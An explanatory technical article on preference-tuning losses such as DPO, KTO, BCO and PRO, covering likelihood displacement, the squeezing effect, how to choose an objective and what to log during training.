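DPO widens the gap in likelihood between preferred and dispreferred answers, but both often become less likely during training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers even though training has lowered the loss. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody has judged.

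The fall can be harmless. If bread answer A loses probability to a rewording of A, users will not notice. Razin and colleagues call this benign and suspect it is the usual case in general chat training, where DPO often works well. They call the displacement catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse answers, such as ones with the opposite meaning. Catastrophic displacement is more likely in tasks with few correct answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to lower performance in mathematics and reasoning.

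### Signs in the training log

Suppose that training on the bread pair continues beyond the stage used so far:

| | Start | Earlier stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of A (preferred) | 0 | +2 | −8 |
| Log-ratio of B (dispreferred) | 0 | −3 | −19 |
| Margin at β = 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.287 |

The loss and the margin both improve throughout, but by the later stage A is about 3,000 times less likely than under the reference model. A developer can see this only by plotting the implied rewards of the preferred and dispreferred answers separately. The plot also has to cover the whole run, because the preferred answers' reward can rise before it falls, as it did briefly under DPO in the vision-language models studied in *ACPO* (2026).

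*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a typical case in which training Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH lowered the log-probabilities of preferred answers by 11.90 nats and those of dispreferred answers by 26.35 nats. The gap between them therefore widened by 14.45 nats.

Output that grows longer is another, weaker sign. Some of the displaced probability may go to answers longer than any in the data, but raters often prefer longer answers and the model may have learned this preference. Comparing the length of the model's output with that of the preferred answers helps to distinguish these two explanations.

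### Pairs with similar answers

Earlier explanations blamed limited model capacity, interference between training examples or the supervised stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that none of these is necessary. They trained each model on one prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement, and the preferred and dispreferred answers were single tokens. These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts:

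| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", its probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes". Similar falls occurred with IPO and in models that had not been through supervised fine-tuning.

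Likelihoods fall because of how a model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and has another vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector and the hidden embedding. To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". This also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

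An invented example with two numbers per token, roughly "agreement" and "emphasis", shows how No can lose. The direction of movement is (−1, 0) − (−2, 1) = (1, −1), and the last two columns give the initial rate of change per unit moved:

| Token | Its numbers | Starting probability | Logit | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 0) | 0.10 | +1 | +1.9 |
| No | (−1, 0) | 0.85 | −1 | −0.1 |
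| Never | (−2, 1) | 0.05 | −3 | −2.1 |

The log-probability of "No" rises by 2 nats relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains most. This is because "No" differs from "Never" here by disagreeing less, so the update favours agreement. Training also adjusts the tokens' own parameters, which helps "No", so its probability can rise or fall overall.

For answers of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S_w and S_l be the sums of the hidden embeddings over the preferred and dispreferred answers. Then

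CHES = ⟨S_w, S_l⟩ − ‖S_w‖²

where the first term is an inner product and the second a squared length. A higher score means more similar answers. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as if training could set each one freely, and replaces a set of coefficients, which are mostly positive in real models, with ones. Computing the scores takes one pass of the model over the dataset.

To test the measure, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took groups of 512 at five points in the ranking and trained a model on each group. The preferred answers' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither the edit distance between the two texts nor the similarity of their final embeddings predicted the fall. The raw CHES score partly measures length, though. Nearly all the inner products are positive, so pairs whose dispreferred answer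 is longer, like the bread answers, tend to score high. This length effect may partly explain why the score ranked the groups perfectly.

Displacement can also undermine safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts. They sampled two answers to each prompt from each model and preferred refusals to compliant answers. For over 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so they used a reward model to choose between them. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama.

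Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results. Training on all the data with a supervised term added to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. The filter mostly kept pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer, which a developer with labelled answers could select without computing embeddings.

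### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) starts from the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. When a gradient step lowers the log-probability of one token, it lowers that token's logit and raises the logit of each other token in proportion to its own probability, so the most probable of the other tokens gains most.

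Take the next word after "Bread goes stale because of its", with a step size of 1:

| Next word | Before | After pushing down "yeast" | After pushing down "starch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| starch | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.743 |
| water | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| crust | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| yeast | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Lowering the probability of "yeast" frees less than 0.01, but "starch" gains 0.09, mostly taken from "water" and "crust". Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Pushing down the likeliest word has a milder effect, and all the other words gain. The damage is therefore greatest when the dispreferred answer was already improbable, which is common when another model or a person wrote it. DPO's gradient weight depends on the margin, so it does not vanish just because an answer has become very unlikely.

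The table leaves out DPO's upward push on the preferred answer. If both answers are single tokens after the same prompt, this push and the downward push on the rejected answer have equal weight, and their side effects on the other logits cancel exactly. The softmax alone therefore cannot explain Razin and colleagues' one-token results. The explanation also needs the overlap between the tokens' embeddings. Squeezing can matter once the two answers have diverged, because the upward and downward pushes then act on different next-token distributions.

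To find out where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen 1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. They tracked the training answers and several related texts, such as rephrasings by ChatGPT, and all of them became less likely during DPO. But the log-probability of the most likely token at each position in the preferred answer, summed over positions, rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This sum is not the probability of an answer the model would write, because each token follows the preferred text rather than the model's own. The rise shows that the next-token distributions became much more peaked, which may explain why over-trained models repeat phrases.

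One remedy is to fine-tune on both the preferred and the dispreferred answers before DPO, which makes the dispreferred answers less improbable. The resulting model was slightly worse before DPO than one fine-tuned on preferred answers alone. After four passes of DPO on each model, it won 69 per cent of comparisons against the other with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 per cent with Claude. After six passes, the figures were 67 and 54 per cent.

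Squeezing may also explain why DPO tends to work better on answers sampled from the current model, which are seldom very improbable. But such sampling does not make pairs of similar answers safe to train on. Razin and colleagues' refusal data consisted of the models' own answers, and the refusal rates still collapsed.

Later papers mostly accept that pushing down dispreferred answers causes the harm, but draw different conclusions from this. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing to unregulated gradients from "easy negatives", bad answers to which the model already gives low probability, rather than to an inherent flaw in preference optimisation. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to errors that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. It changes the optimiser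 to compute each gradient at nearby weights where the loss is higher.

Other methods weaken the gradient that lowers the dispreferred answer's likelihood. *ACPO* multiplies this gradient by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the model approaches a target. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens it only where the dispreferred answer is already very improbable, on the grounds that many other bad answers still carry useful information. Its argument implies that a method that keeps the preferred answer's likelihood from falling may show a smaller final margin than DPO in the training logs without making bad answers any likelier.

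Ren and Sutherland found that the likelihood of preferred answers fell further when the model had spent longer in supervised fine-tuning beforehand. The fall is avoidable, since preferred answers became more likely in some groups of pairs. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, a 2026 thesis, describes an argument that it is inevitable because the expected log-ratio amounts to a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. For answers drawn from the reference model, the average log-ratio is −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is negative whenever the two models differ. If supervised training had made the reference model match the preferred answers exactly, their average log-probability could only fall, but real fine-tuning stops well short of an exact match.

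### Splitting DPO's loss in two

The explanations based on embeddings and squeezing describe what individual gradient steps do. In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen instead look for the cause of falling likelihoods in the loss itself. They split the loss into two parts to trace likelihood underdetermination, which means that the loss does not change when both log-probabilities fall by the same amount.

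The split rests on the fact that σ(m) and σ(−m) are the chances of opposite verdicts, so log σ(m) − log σ(−m) is the log odds, m. Any two numbers equal their average plus or minus half their difference. Applied to log σ(m), this gives

−log σ(m) = −m/2 − ½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

For the bread pair, with m = 0.5, the two parts are −0.250 and 0.724, which add up to DPO's loss of 0.474. If the rater had preferred B, m would be −0.5 and the first part would be +0.250, but the second would still be 0.724 because it doesn't depend on which response the rater preferred.

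That first part, −m/2, is −½r_θ(x, y_w) + ½r_θ(x, y_l). It pushes each answer up or down separately, with a constant strength. Averaged over all comparisons for a prompt, it becomes

−E[s(y) · r_θ(x, y)], where s(y) = (average win rate of y) − ½

An answer that beats a random rival 75 per cent of the time has a score s(y) of 0.25. Because each answer has its own score, the score need not come from comparisons. A thumbs-up can count as +½ and a thumbs-down as −½, or the score can be a numerical rating. Guo and colleagues then subtract the prompt's average score from each answer's score, so that the scores sum to zero, as they do for comparisons.

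The other part is a regulariser. It is lowest at m = 0, where the log-likelihood gap between the two answers is the same under the policy as under the reference model, and it rises equally in both directions. It needs no labels, so a developer could compute it for any two answers, judged or not. DPO computes it only for the judged pair, and Guo and colleagues identify this as the source of the underdetermination. If the log-likelihoods of A and B both fall by 10 nats, the difference between them is unchanged, but each is 10 nats lower relative to every other answer. A regulariser that covered those other pairs would reflect the change.

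With the complete regulariser, any optimum provably multiplies the reference probability of every unjudged answer by the same constant, C. Answers with positive scores get a multiplier larger than C, and answers with negative scores get a smaller one. For a single pair, this guarantees that the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was under the reference model. If its multiplier were 1 or less, all the others would be below 1 and the probabilities could not sum to 1.

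Underdetermination explains why the loss doesn't stop likelihoods from falling, but not why they fall rather than rise. Guo and colleagues suggest that the cause is forgetting. After supervised training, the judged answers are far more probable than meaningless text, so a general disturbance of the weights is likely to make them less probable. Once the margin is wide, no gradient remains to restore their likelihoods.

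Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, give a more formal reason. They prove that DPO's loss also follows from a version of the KL-regularised objective that penalises only the judged answers. For each judged answer, the penalty is proportional to t log t, where t is π_θ/π_ref, and it is lowest at t = 1/e. At this objective's optimum, both judged answers have no more than 37 per cent of their reference probability, as long as some unjudged answer has a reward at least as high. That condition is easy to meet because only two answers are judged and a vast number are not. But the proof concerns the optimum of this modified objective, and it doesn't show that gradient descent on DPO's loss must lead there.

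### PRO and the hyper response

Computing the complete regulariser would require every possible answer, so Guo and colleagues approximate it in proximalized preference optimisation (PRO). PRO groups all the unjudged answers into a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the judged answers, so the policy does not have to generate any text. The loss combines the score term with α/2 times the average regulariser over all pairs drawn from the judged answers and the hyper response.

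The coefficient α has to be large enough for an optimum to exist. The push from the scores never fades, while the regulariser's pull has a maximum strength. In DPO the two balance only at an infinite margin when a pair has one verdict. Let η be the combined weight that the regulariser places on the two judged answers, split equally between them. Guo and colleagues prove that an optimum exists for a single pair if

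α ≥ 1/η²

With η = 0.5, an α of 4 or more meets this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since at the same η the loss already has a finite minimum for any α above about 1.33. At exactly 1/η², the comparison between the two judged answers has the same relative weight as in DPO, so PRO's loss is a multiple of DPO's plus terms that tie each answer to the hyper response. Scaled to match DPO, the losses for the bread pair are:

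| Rewards of A and B | DPO | PRO (η = 0.5, α = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and −0.3 | 0.474 | 0.506 |
| −0.8 and −1.3 | 0.474 | 1.026 |

PRO's loss doubles when the log-likelihoods of both answers fall by 10 nats. The loss is lowest when the two rewards are about +0.53 and −0.53, which at β = 0.1 means log-likelihoods about 5.3 nats above and below the reference model's.

These figures take the hyper response's reward to be zero. Two answers with log-probabilities near −40 leave almost all the probability to the rest, so the true value is zero to many decimal places. Guo and colleagues set it to zero in all their reported experiments. In practice, PRO therefore pulls each judged answer's log-ratio towards zero. PRO's loss does not change when probability moves from one unjudged answer to another, such as from a good rewording to a repetitive text, because the total for the hyper response stays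 the same.

When a prompt has only one answer with a binary label, as can happen in product logs, PRO's subtraction of the prompt's average leaves a score of zero. A developer would have to subtract an average over many prompts instead, which brings back the problem of a shared reference point.

### Drift under KTO

In the PRO experiments, KTO's average output grew from 113.6 to 235.6 tokens and its win rate fell by 6.64 per cent, even though KTO trains on single labels and its loss on a good answer rises when that answer becomes less likely. Guo and colleagues offer only a hypothesis about the cause.

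One plausible contributor is the small gradient weight that KTO gives to answers far below its reference point, so the loss reflects the fall in their likelihood but barely corrects it. Length alone doesn't prove that the labelled answers lost probability, but logging their average log-ratio would show whether they did in a given run. BCO has a different weakness, because its reference point moves with any shift common to all the rewards.

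### Other ways to hold up the preferred answer

Several losses add a term that constrains the log-ratios of individual answers as well as the gap between them. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the gap whenever the preferred answer's log-ratio is negative. At the later stage of the bread example, the gap is 11 nats and the preferred answer, A, has a log-ratio of −8 nats, so a penalty coefficient of 1 would reduce the gap used in the loss to 3 nats. Cal-DPO adds two squared errors that pull the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers towards 1/(2β) and −1/(2β) respectively.

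Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) classifies each answer separately instead of comparing rewards. It turns the scores of K answers to a prompt into weights w that sum to one, and the optimal implied reward of an answer is log(Kw). Answers with above-average weight should therefore become more likely, and those with below-average weight less likely. NCA needs several answers per prompt because with only one, w is 1 and the target is log 1 = 0, whatever the score.

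For one clear verdict on the bread pair at β = 0.1, the remedies aim for different levels:

| Method | Log-ratio of A | Log-ratio of B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| DPO-Positive | Penalised below 0 | No lower limit |
| Cal-DPO | About +5 nats | About −5 nats |
| NCA, all the weight on A | +6.9 nats | No lower limit |
| PRO (η = 0.5, α = 4) | +5.3 nats | −5.3 nats |

The simplest anchor is a supervised term, −λ log π_θ(y_w|x), added to DPO's loss. Guo and colleagues object that such additions may work against the purpose of alignment, and the term, like ORPO's, does risk teaching the model to imitate poor answers. It also does not stop the likelihood of dispreferred answers from falling. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a length-normalised DPO loss with a supervised term kept the preferred answers' reward between −0.072 and +0.052, while the dispreferred answers'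 reward fell to −14.2. Almost all of the margin came from making dispreferred answers less likely, and the model still lost ability on some tasks. The paper does not establish that lowering these likelihoods caused the lost ability, but the result shows that a steady reward for preferred answers does not guarantee that the model keeps its abilities.

Pipano and colleagues change the divergence in the objective instead of adding a term. Their loss, SquaredPO, replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1, so the penalty no longer favours lowering the probabilities of the judged answers. The implied reward becomes β(log t)/t. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes over pairs of Reddit summaries. Among preferred summaries whose probability fell in the first pass, the probability kept falling for 99.63 per cent under DPO and 4.21 per cent under SquaredPO. Overall, SquaredPO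 performed about as well as DPO.

Part of this stability comes from stopping early. With the bread answers at +2 and −3 nats, SquaredPO's rewards are 0.03 and −6.03, and its loss is already only 0.002. The reward for a preferred answer also peaks at 1 nat above the reference and then declines, so SquaredPO would push A back down from 2 nats. A developer who wants preferred answers to become much more likely would do better with Cal-DPO or PRO, whose targets at this β are about five times higher.

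## Choosing an objective and checking the result

Published comparisons differ on which loss is best, and Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that none is superior in every setting. A developer therefore has to choose a loss for a particular dataset and check the result. A sensible order is to examine the data, pick two or three candidate losses, tune each separately and compare the trained models on new prompts.

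### Examining the data

The first thing to consider when choosing an objective is the form in which people gave their judgements, because every conversion to another form loses some information. A pairwise loss can use comparisons between answers as they are, while KTO and BCO can use every label given to a single answer.

Whether anyone judged the answers also matters. When Ma and colleagues used other people's writing as the "bad" examples for a user, KTO and BCO scored lower on all five writing tasks than CoPE, a DPO-based method that generates its own rejected answers.

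Having a second person judge a few hundred records helps to estimate the noise. If two raters each mislabel 20 per cent of answers at random, they will agree 68 per cent of the time. For paired data, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend DPO when there is little noise and few contradictions, because KTO may underfit in that case. They recommend KTO when there is enough noise and contradiction. They base this advice on their theoretical analysis, so it is a good reason to try KTO on noisy comparisons but not to leave out DPO.

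Data with single labels needs two more checks. The first is the number of good and bad labels, because a large imbalance calls for weights or resampling. The second is whether a simple classifier can predict the label from the prompt alone. If it does much better than guessing, the good and bad answers come from different kinds of prompt, and the data may need BCO's prompt weights.

The final step is to compare the reference model's log-probabilities for the recorded answers with those for answers it generates itself. If the recorded answers are far less likely, fine-tuning on them before using a loss that lowers the probability of some answers helps limit squeezing.

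| Data or situation | Candidates | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with several verdicts per pair | DPO | Conflicting verdicts give a finite optimal margin |
| Comparisons with one verdict per pair | DPO stopped early, IPO | DPO has no finite optimum for such a pair, while IPO has a fixed target |
| Noisy or contradictory comparisons | DPO, KTO on split pairs | KTO gives little weight to labels that the policy strongly contradicts |
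| Comparisons of answers with very different lengths | SimPO, DPO | SimPO scores the average token, not the total |
| Single labels on similar prompts | BCO, KTO | BCO keeps learning from answers that have drifted, while KTO is less sensitive to wrong labels |
| Single labels on different kinds of prompt | BCO with prompt weights | The weights correct part of the mismatch |
| Good and bad answers to the same prompts | DPO on built pairs, BCO | Pairing removes differences in difficulty between prompts |
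| Only good answers | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO gives much the same result with more machinery |
| A pretrained model with no supervised stage | ORPO, KTO | ORPO includes a supervised term, and KTO keeps answers at a normal length |
| Tasks with few correct answers | DPO with a supervised term, PRO | Probability that leaves a correct answer will probably go to a wrong one |

The row on pretrained models includes KTO because of tests with Llama models from 2023. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that, at 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO alone did about as well as supervised training followed by KTO. With DPO alone, answers became much longer, and the models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations.

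### Tuning each candidate separately

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that results depended more on the learning rate than on any other setting. The best rate for KTO is usually several times DPO's, so using the same rate for both puts at least one at a disadvantage. The best β also differs between objectives. In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo and colleagues found that KTO did best on Anthropic-HH at a β of 0.03 and the single-label version of PRO at 0.003.

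Three learning rates and three values of β make nine short runs per loss, which is a reasonable budget for a model of a few billion parameters. Every loss should get the same number of runs, because the best of nine noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of three even when the losses are equally good. For the same reason, the prompts used to choose the settings should be different from those used for the reported score. On a test with 805 prompts, a win rate of 18 per cent has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Picking the best of five equally good settings could then inflate the reported score by up to 1.6 points.

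Detecting a small difference between two models requires a large test. In a direct comparison, a win rate of 53 per cent is two standard errors above 50 per cent only when the test has about 1,100 prompts. The comparison should also include the starting model, since training may have made all the candidates worse than it.

### Why published results conflict

Three of the papers that introduced new losses also compared DPO with KTO:

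| | Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024) | Jung and colleagues (2025) | Guo and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Zephyr-β-SFT, 7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-sft |
| Data | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
| Settings | DPO's learning rate for every loss | 5e-7 for every loss | Best of five values of β for each loss |
| Test | GSM8K, % correct | Arena-Hard, % wins | AlpacaEval 2, % wins, corrected for length |
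| Starting model | 39.0 | 26.9 | 8.7 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 29.5 | 18.4 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 27.8 | 17.4 |
| Other losses | KTO on one answer per prompt 50.0, ORPO 36.5 | BCO 31.4, NCA 29.6, IPO 20.4 | PRO 20.2 on pairs and 20.5 on single labels, NCA 17.2 |

Ethayarajh's and Guo's teams both trained 7-billion-parameter models derived from Mistral on UltraFeedback, but KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points in one experiment and trailed it by a point in the other. The choice of test probably accounts for much of this difference. In the 2024 experiment by Ethayarajh's team, KTO led by 8.5 points on the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, but by only 0.4 on the exam questions of MMLU and 0.8 on HumanEval, a programming test. Guo's team found KTO ahead on MT-Bench, by 5.98 to 5.52, and on IFEval, which checks whether a model followed explicit instructions, by 25.7 to 19.2. DPO was ahead on the science questions of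 ARC, by 61.8 to 55.4, so a developer who ran only one of these tests could have favoured either method.

KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K is large but imprecise. If the test had 200 questions, as the rounding of the scores suggests, the lead has a standard error of about 5 points. Chance is then unlikely to explain the whole lead, although the true lead could be much smaller. The learning rate doesn't explain it either, because both methods used DPO's usual rate, which should have put KTO at a disadvantage.

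In Jung and colleagues' experiments, the learning rate may well have affected how the methods ranked. They trained KTO at a tenth of the rate its inventors recommend, and the resulting model stayed much closer to the reference model than the DPO and BCO models did. Some of BCO's lead over KTO may therefore come from how far each policy moved from the reference, not from the shape of the loss.

Answer length complicates all the comparisons that use an AI judge. On AlpacaEval 2, Guo and colleagues found DPO 5.2 points ahead of KTO before correcting for length and 1.0 point ahead after. Jung and colleagues report that win rates on UltraFeedback and Capybara rose roughly in proportion to answer length, even though they had told the judge, GPT-4o, to ignore length. On Capybara, Llama-3.2-3B's answers averaged 417 tokens after BCO, 387 after DPO and 323 after KTO. The longer answers may have been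 better, but a win rate alone can't show whether they were.

IPO, by contrast, shortened Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers on Arena-Hard from 830 tokens to 432, and the win rate there fell from 26.9 to 20.4 per cent. IPO had the highest length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2, at 30.3 per cent, compared with 28.6 for BCO, 26.0 for DPO and 23.4 for KTO. Meng and colleagues had found IPO behind DPO on the same test after tuning both methods on another dataset, so IPO's lead may not carry over to other data.

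Each of the three teams also found its own loss best overall. This may not involve any unfairness, since people usually know best how to tune the method they invented. It helps to look at how each team ranked losses it did not invent. Jung's and Guo's teams invented neither DPO nor KTO, and on AlpacaEval 2 both found DPO ahead of KTO after correcting for length, by 1.0 to 2.7 points across three models. On MT-Bench, KTO was ahead on two of the three models. On Arena-Hard, the differences were within the margin of error.

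Ranking objectives only against each other can hide whether they improved the starting model. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 31.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. Only IPO raised this score, to 33.0, while DPO, KTO, NCA and BCO lowered it to between 28.3 and 31.0.

Popularity is a weak guide to choosing an objective. Guo and colleagues cite Llama 3, Qwen2, Mixtral, Tülu 2 and Zephyr as models trained with DPO. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so they do not establish what developers use in 2026. They show that DPO works in practice, but KTO and BCO did not appear until 2024, after Tülu 2 and Zephyr had been released.

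### When one label is rare

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO still beat DPO after they removed 90 per cent of the good answers. In that test they set λ_D, the weight on each good answer, to 13.33, which gave the remaining good answers a third more total weight than the bad ones.

Guo and colleagues went further and removed 99 per cent of the good answers from Anthropic-HH, leaving roughly 1,700 against 170,000 bad ones. They trained Pythia-6.9B with KTO and PRO, each at the β that had worked best on the full data. The win rate against the dataset's preferred answers was 22.56 per cent for KTO and 5.57 for PRO, and both models produced a lot of repeated, meaningless text. Raising β tenfold and then a hundredfold did not solve the problem, but raising α, the weight on PRO's regulariser, did:

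| α | Win rate with 1% of good answers kept | Win rate with 1% of bad answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5.57% | 48.87% |
| 10 | 35.24% | 50.64% |
| 17.5 | 57.21% | 47.83% |
| 25 | 52.02% | 47.94% |

The formula for the loss suggests why α worked and β did not. (Guo and colleagues rescaled α for single labels, so these values are not comparable with the α of 4 in the earlier PRO example.) If a good label counts as +½ and a bad one as −½, the label pushes the implied reward r up or down with a constant strength of ½. The regulariser pulls it back with a strength of α(σ(r) − ½), which can never exceed α/2. The push and the pull balance when

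σ(r) = ½ ± 1/(2α)

At β = 0.003, an α of 2.5 lets a bad answer fall by 282 nats before the push and pull balance, while an α of 17.5 stops it at 38 nats. Raising β to 0.03 with α at 2.5 would stop it sooner, at 28 nats, but that did not fix the model. The remaining difference is how strongly answers can be pulled back once they fall past the balance point. The pull can be at most 2.5 times as strong as the push when α is 2.5, and up to 17.5 times as strong when α is 17.5. When 99 per cent of the labels push answers down and all the answers share the same weights, many answers probably do fall past that point, and only a high α can bring them back.

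PRO's 57.21 per cent is higher than its 53.37 on the full dataset, but the full run used an α of 2.5. Retuning α might have improved that run too. The comparison with KTO is fair only if Guo and colleagues raised KTO's weights to match the imbalance. By Ethayarajh and colleagues' rule, λ_D should have been at least 100. With equal weights, the bad answers would have had a hundred times the total weight of the good ones.

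When Guo and colleagues instead removed 99 per cent of the bad answers, both methods did well without special tuning, and KTO's win rate was 48.33 per cent. A shortage of good answers is therefore the more serious problem. A developer with very few thumbs-up answers can weight them more heavily or, as Jung and colleagues did for BCO, sample them more often. Neither adds information, so it is worth paying people to write or approve more good answers.

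### When feedback and use come from different domains

A developer may have feedback on one kind of prompt and deploy the model on another. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared five methods in this situation, none of which they had invented. They tested DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average.

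In their main test, the feedback consisted of comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and the new domain was news articles. GPT-5-nano compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. These are the win rates for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent:

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| Supervised, on Reddit summaries | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
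| The same, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| The same, then KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 |
| The same, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |
| KTO without a supervised stage | 79.0 | 41.0 | 38.0 |

The gap between a model's scores on Reddit posts and on news articles is a poor basis for choosing between DPO and GRPO. The two score almost the same on news articles, and GRPO has the smaller gap because it gained only 3 points on Reddit posts, where DPO gained 30. Karouzos and colleagues emphasise this gap and conclude that models trained on a fixed dataset with losses such as DPO and KTO specialise too much. But the untrained model already had a gap of 29 points, so much of the difference was there before training. A developer who cares about news articles should compare the scores on news articles.

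The supervised stage had a larger effect. Adding news summaries to the Reddit ones in that stage raised DPO's win rate on news from 58.1 to 68.5 per cent, without any new comparisons. The largest gain came from using a stronger model as a teacher. For each news article, Karouzos and colleagues treated the teacher's summary as preferred and the human-written one as dispreferred. Supervised training on the teacher's summaries alone reached 83.4 per cent. Adding a preference stage did not improve this, as KTO reached 83.0, ORPO 82.4 and DPO 78.5. The gain therefore came from imitating the teacher, and a tenth of the teacher's data was enough.

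This gain came with a loss of variety that the AI judge's scores did not reflect. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much a model's summaries of the same text differed in meaning. The score was 0.46 after supervised training on Reddit, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit and at most 0.08 after DPO, KTO or ORPO on the teacher's data. About 10 per cent of the summaries from models trained on the teacher's data followed one template beginning "The article discusses", compared with 0.2 per cent of human-written summaries.

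DPO can make a model less safe than it was after supervised training. After supervised training on a teacher's answers, 95.6 per cent of OLMo-3-7B's answers to prompts about violence were safe, according to OpenAI's moderation tool. DPO on the same data lowered this to 63.1 per cent, while KTO and ORPO kept it above 95 per cent. DPO did not cause a similar drop with Llama. A developer should therefore test refusals again after the preference stage, even if the model passed before it.

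Shifts between more similar domains caused fewer problems. Models trained on answers to engineering questions did about as well on cooking questions, although they often answered them in an engineer's style. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalise this style, those models' scores fell by 3 to 4 points.

### What to log

The training loss and the margin can improve while the model gets worse, so a developer also needs to sample answers during training. A fixed set of about 200 prompts is enough to track length, repetition and the KL divergence from the reference model.

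Jung and colleagues estimated the divergence with less computation by averaging the log-ratios of the recorded answers and reversing the sign, which requires no sampling. However, this measures KL in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy, and assumes that the recorded answers resemble the reference model's own. At the later stage of the bread example, where the log-ratios were −8 and −19, the estimate would be 13.5 nats. It rises whenever both answers become less likely, so it can't be used to distinguish useful learning from likelihood displacement.

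Some human judgements are still necessary. In a check on the engineering and cooking questions, Karouzos and colleagues' AI judge agreed with people 62 to 80 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 69 to 77 per cent. Random errors of this size average out over many prompts, but a blind spot such as the one for repeated templates does not.

| What to log | Warning sign | Likely meaning | What to try |
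|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratios of good and bad answers, plotted separately | Both fall | The learning rate is too high, or the loss leaves the common level free | Lower the rate, then add a supervised term or switch to PRO |
| | Good answers stay flat while bad ones fall | Often harmless if the model had already trained on the good answers | Check the win rate before changing anything |
| Training loss | It falls well below the level that rater disagreement allows | The policy is memorising individual verdicts | Make fewer passes through the data |
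| Reference point | KTO's estimate stays at zero | The clamp is binding | Set it to zero to save computation, or try BCO |
| | BCO's δ moves towards the rewards of the commoner label | The code pools both classes into one average | Keep a separate average for each class |
| KL on the policy's own answers | It stays close to zero | The policy has hardly moved | Raise the learning rate |
| | It climbs while the win rate stays flat | The policy is changing without improving | Stop earlier or raise β |
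| Answer length | It grows well beyond that of the preferred answers | Probability has moved to unjudged answers, or the model has learned that raters like length | Correct the win rate for length and read a sample |
| Win rate against the starting model on held-out prompts | It falls while the margin grows | Training has gone on too long | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Share of answers with the same opening words | It rises | The policy is collapsing onto a template | Use more varied preferred answers |
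| Refusals and scores on unrelated tasks | They fall | Training is undoing earlier behaviour | Lower the learning rate, or mix in data for those tasks |
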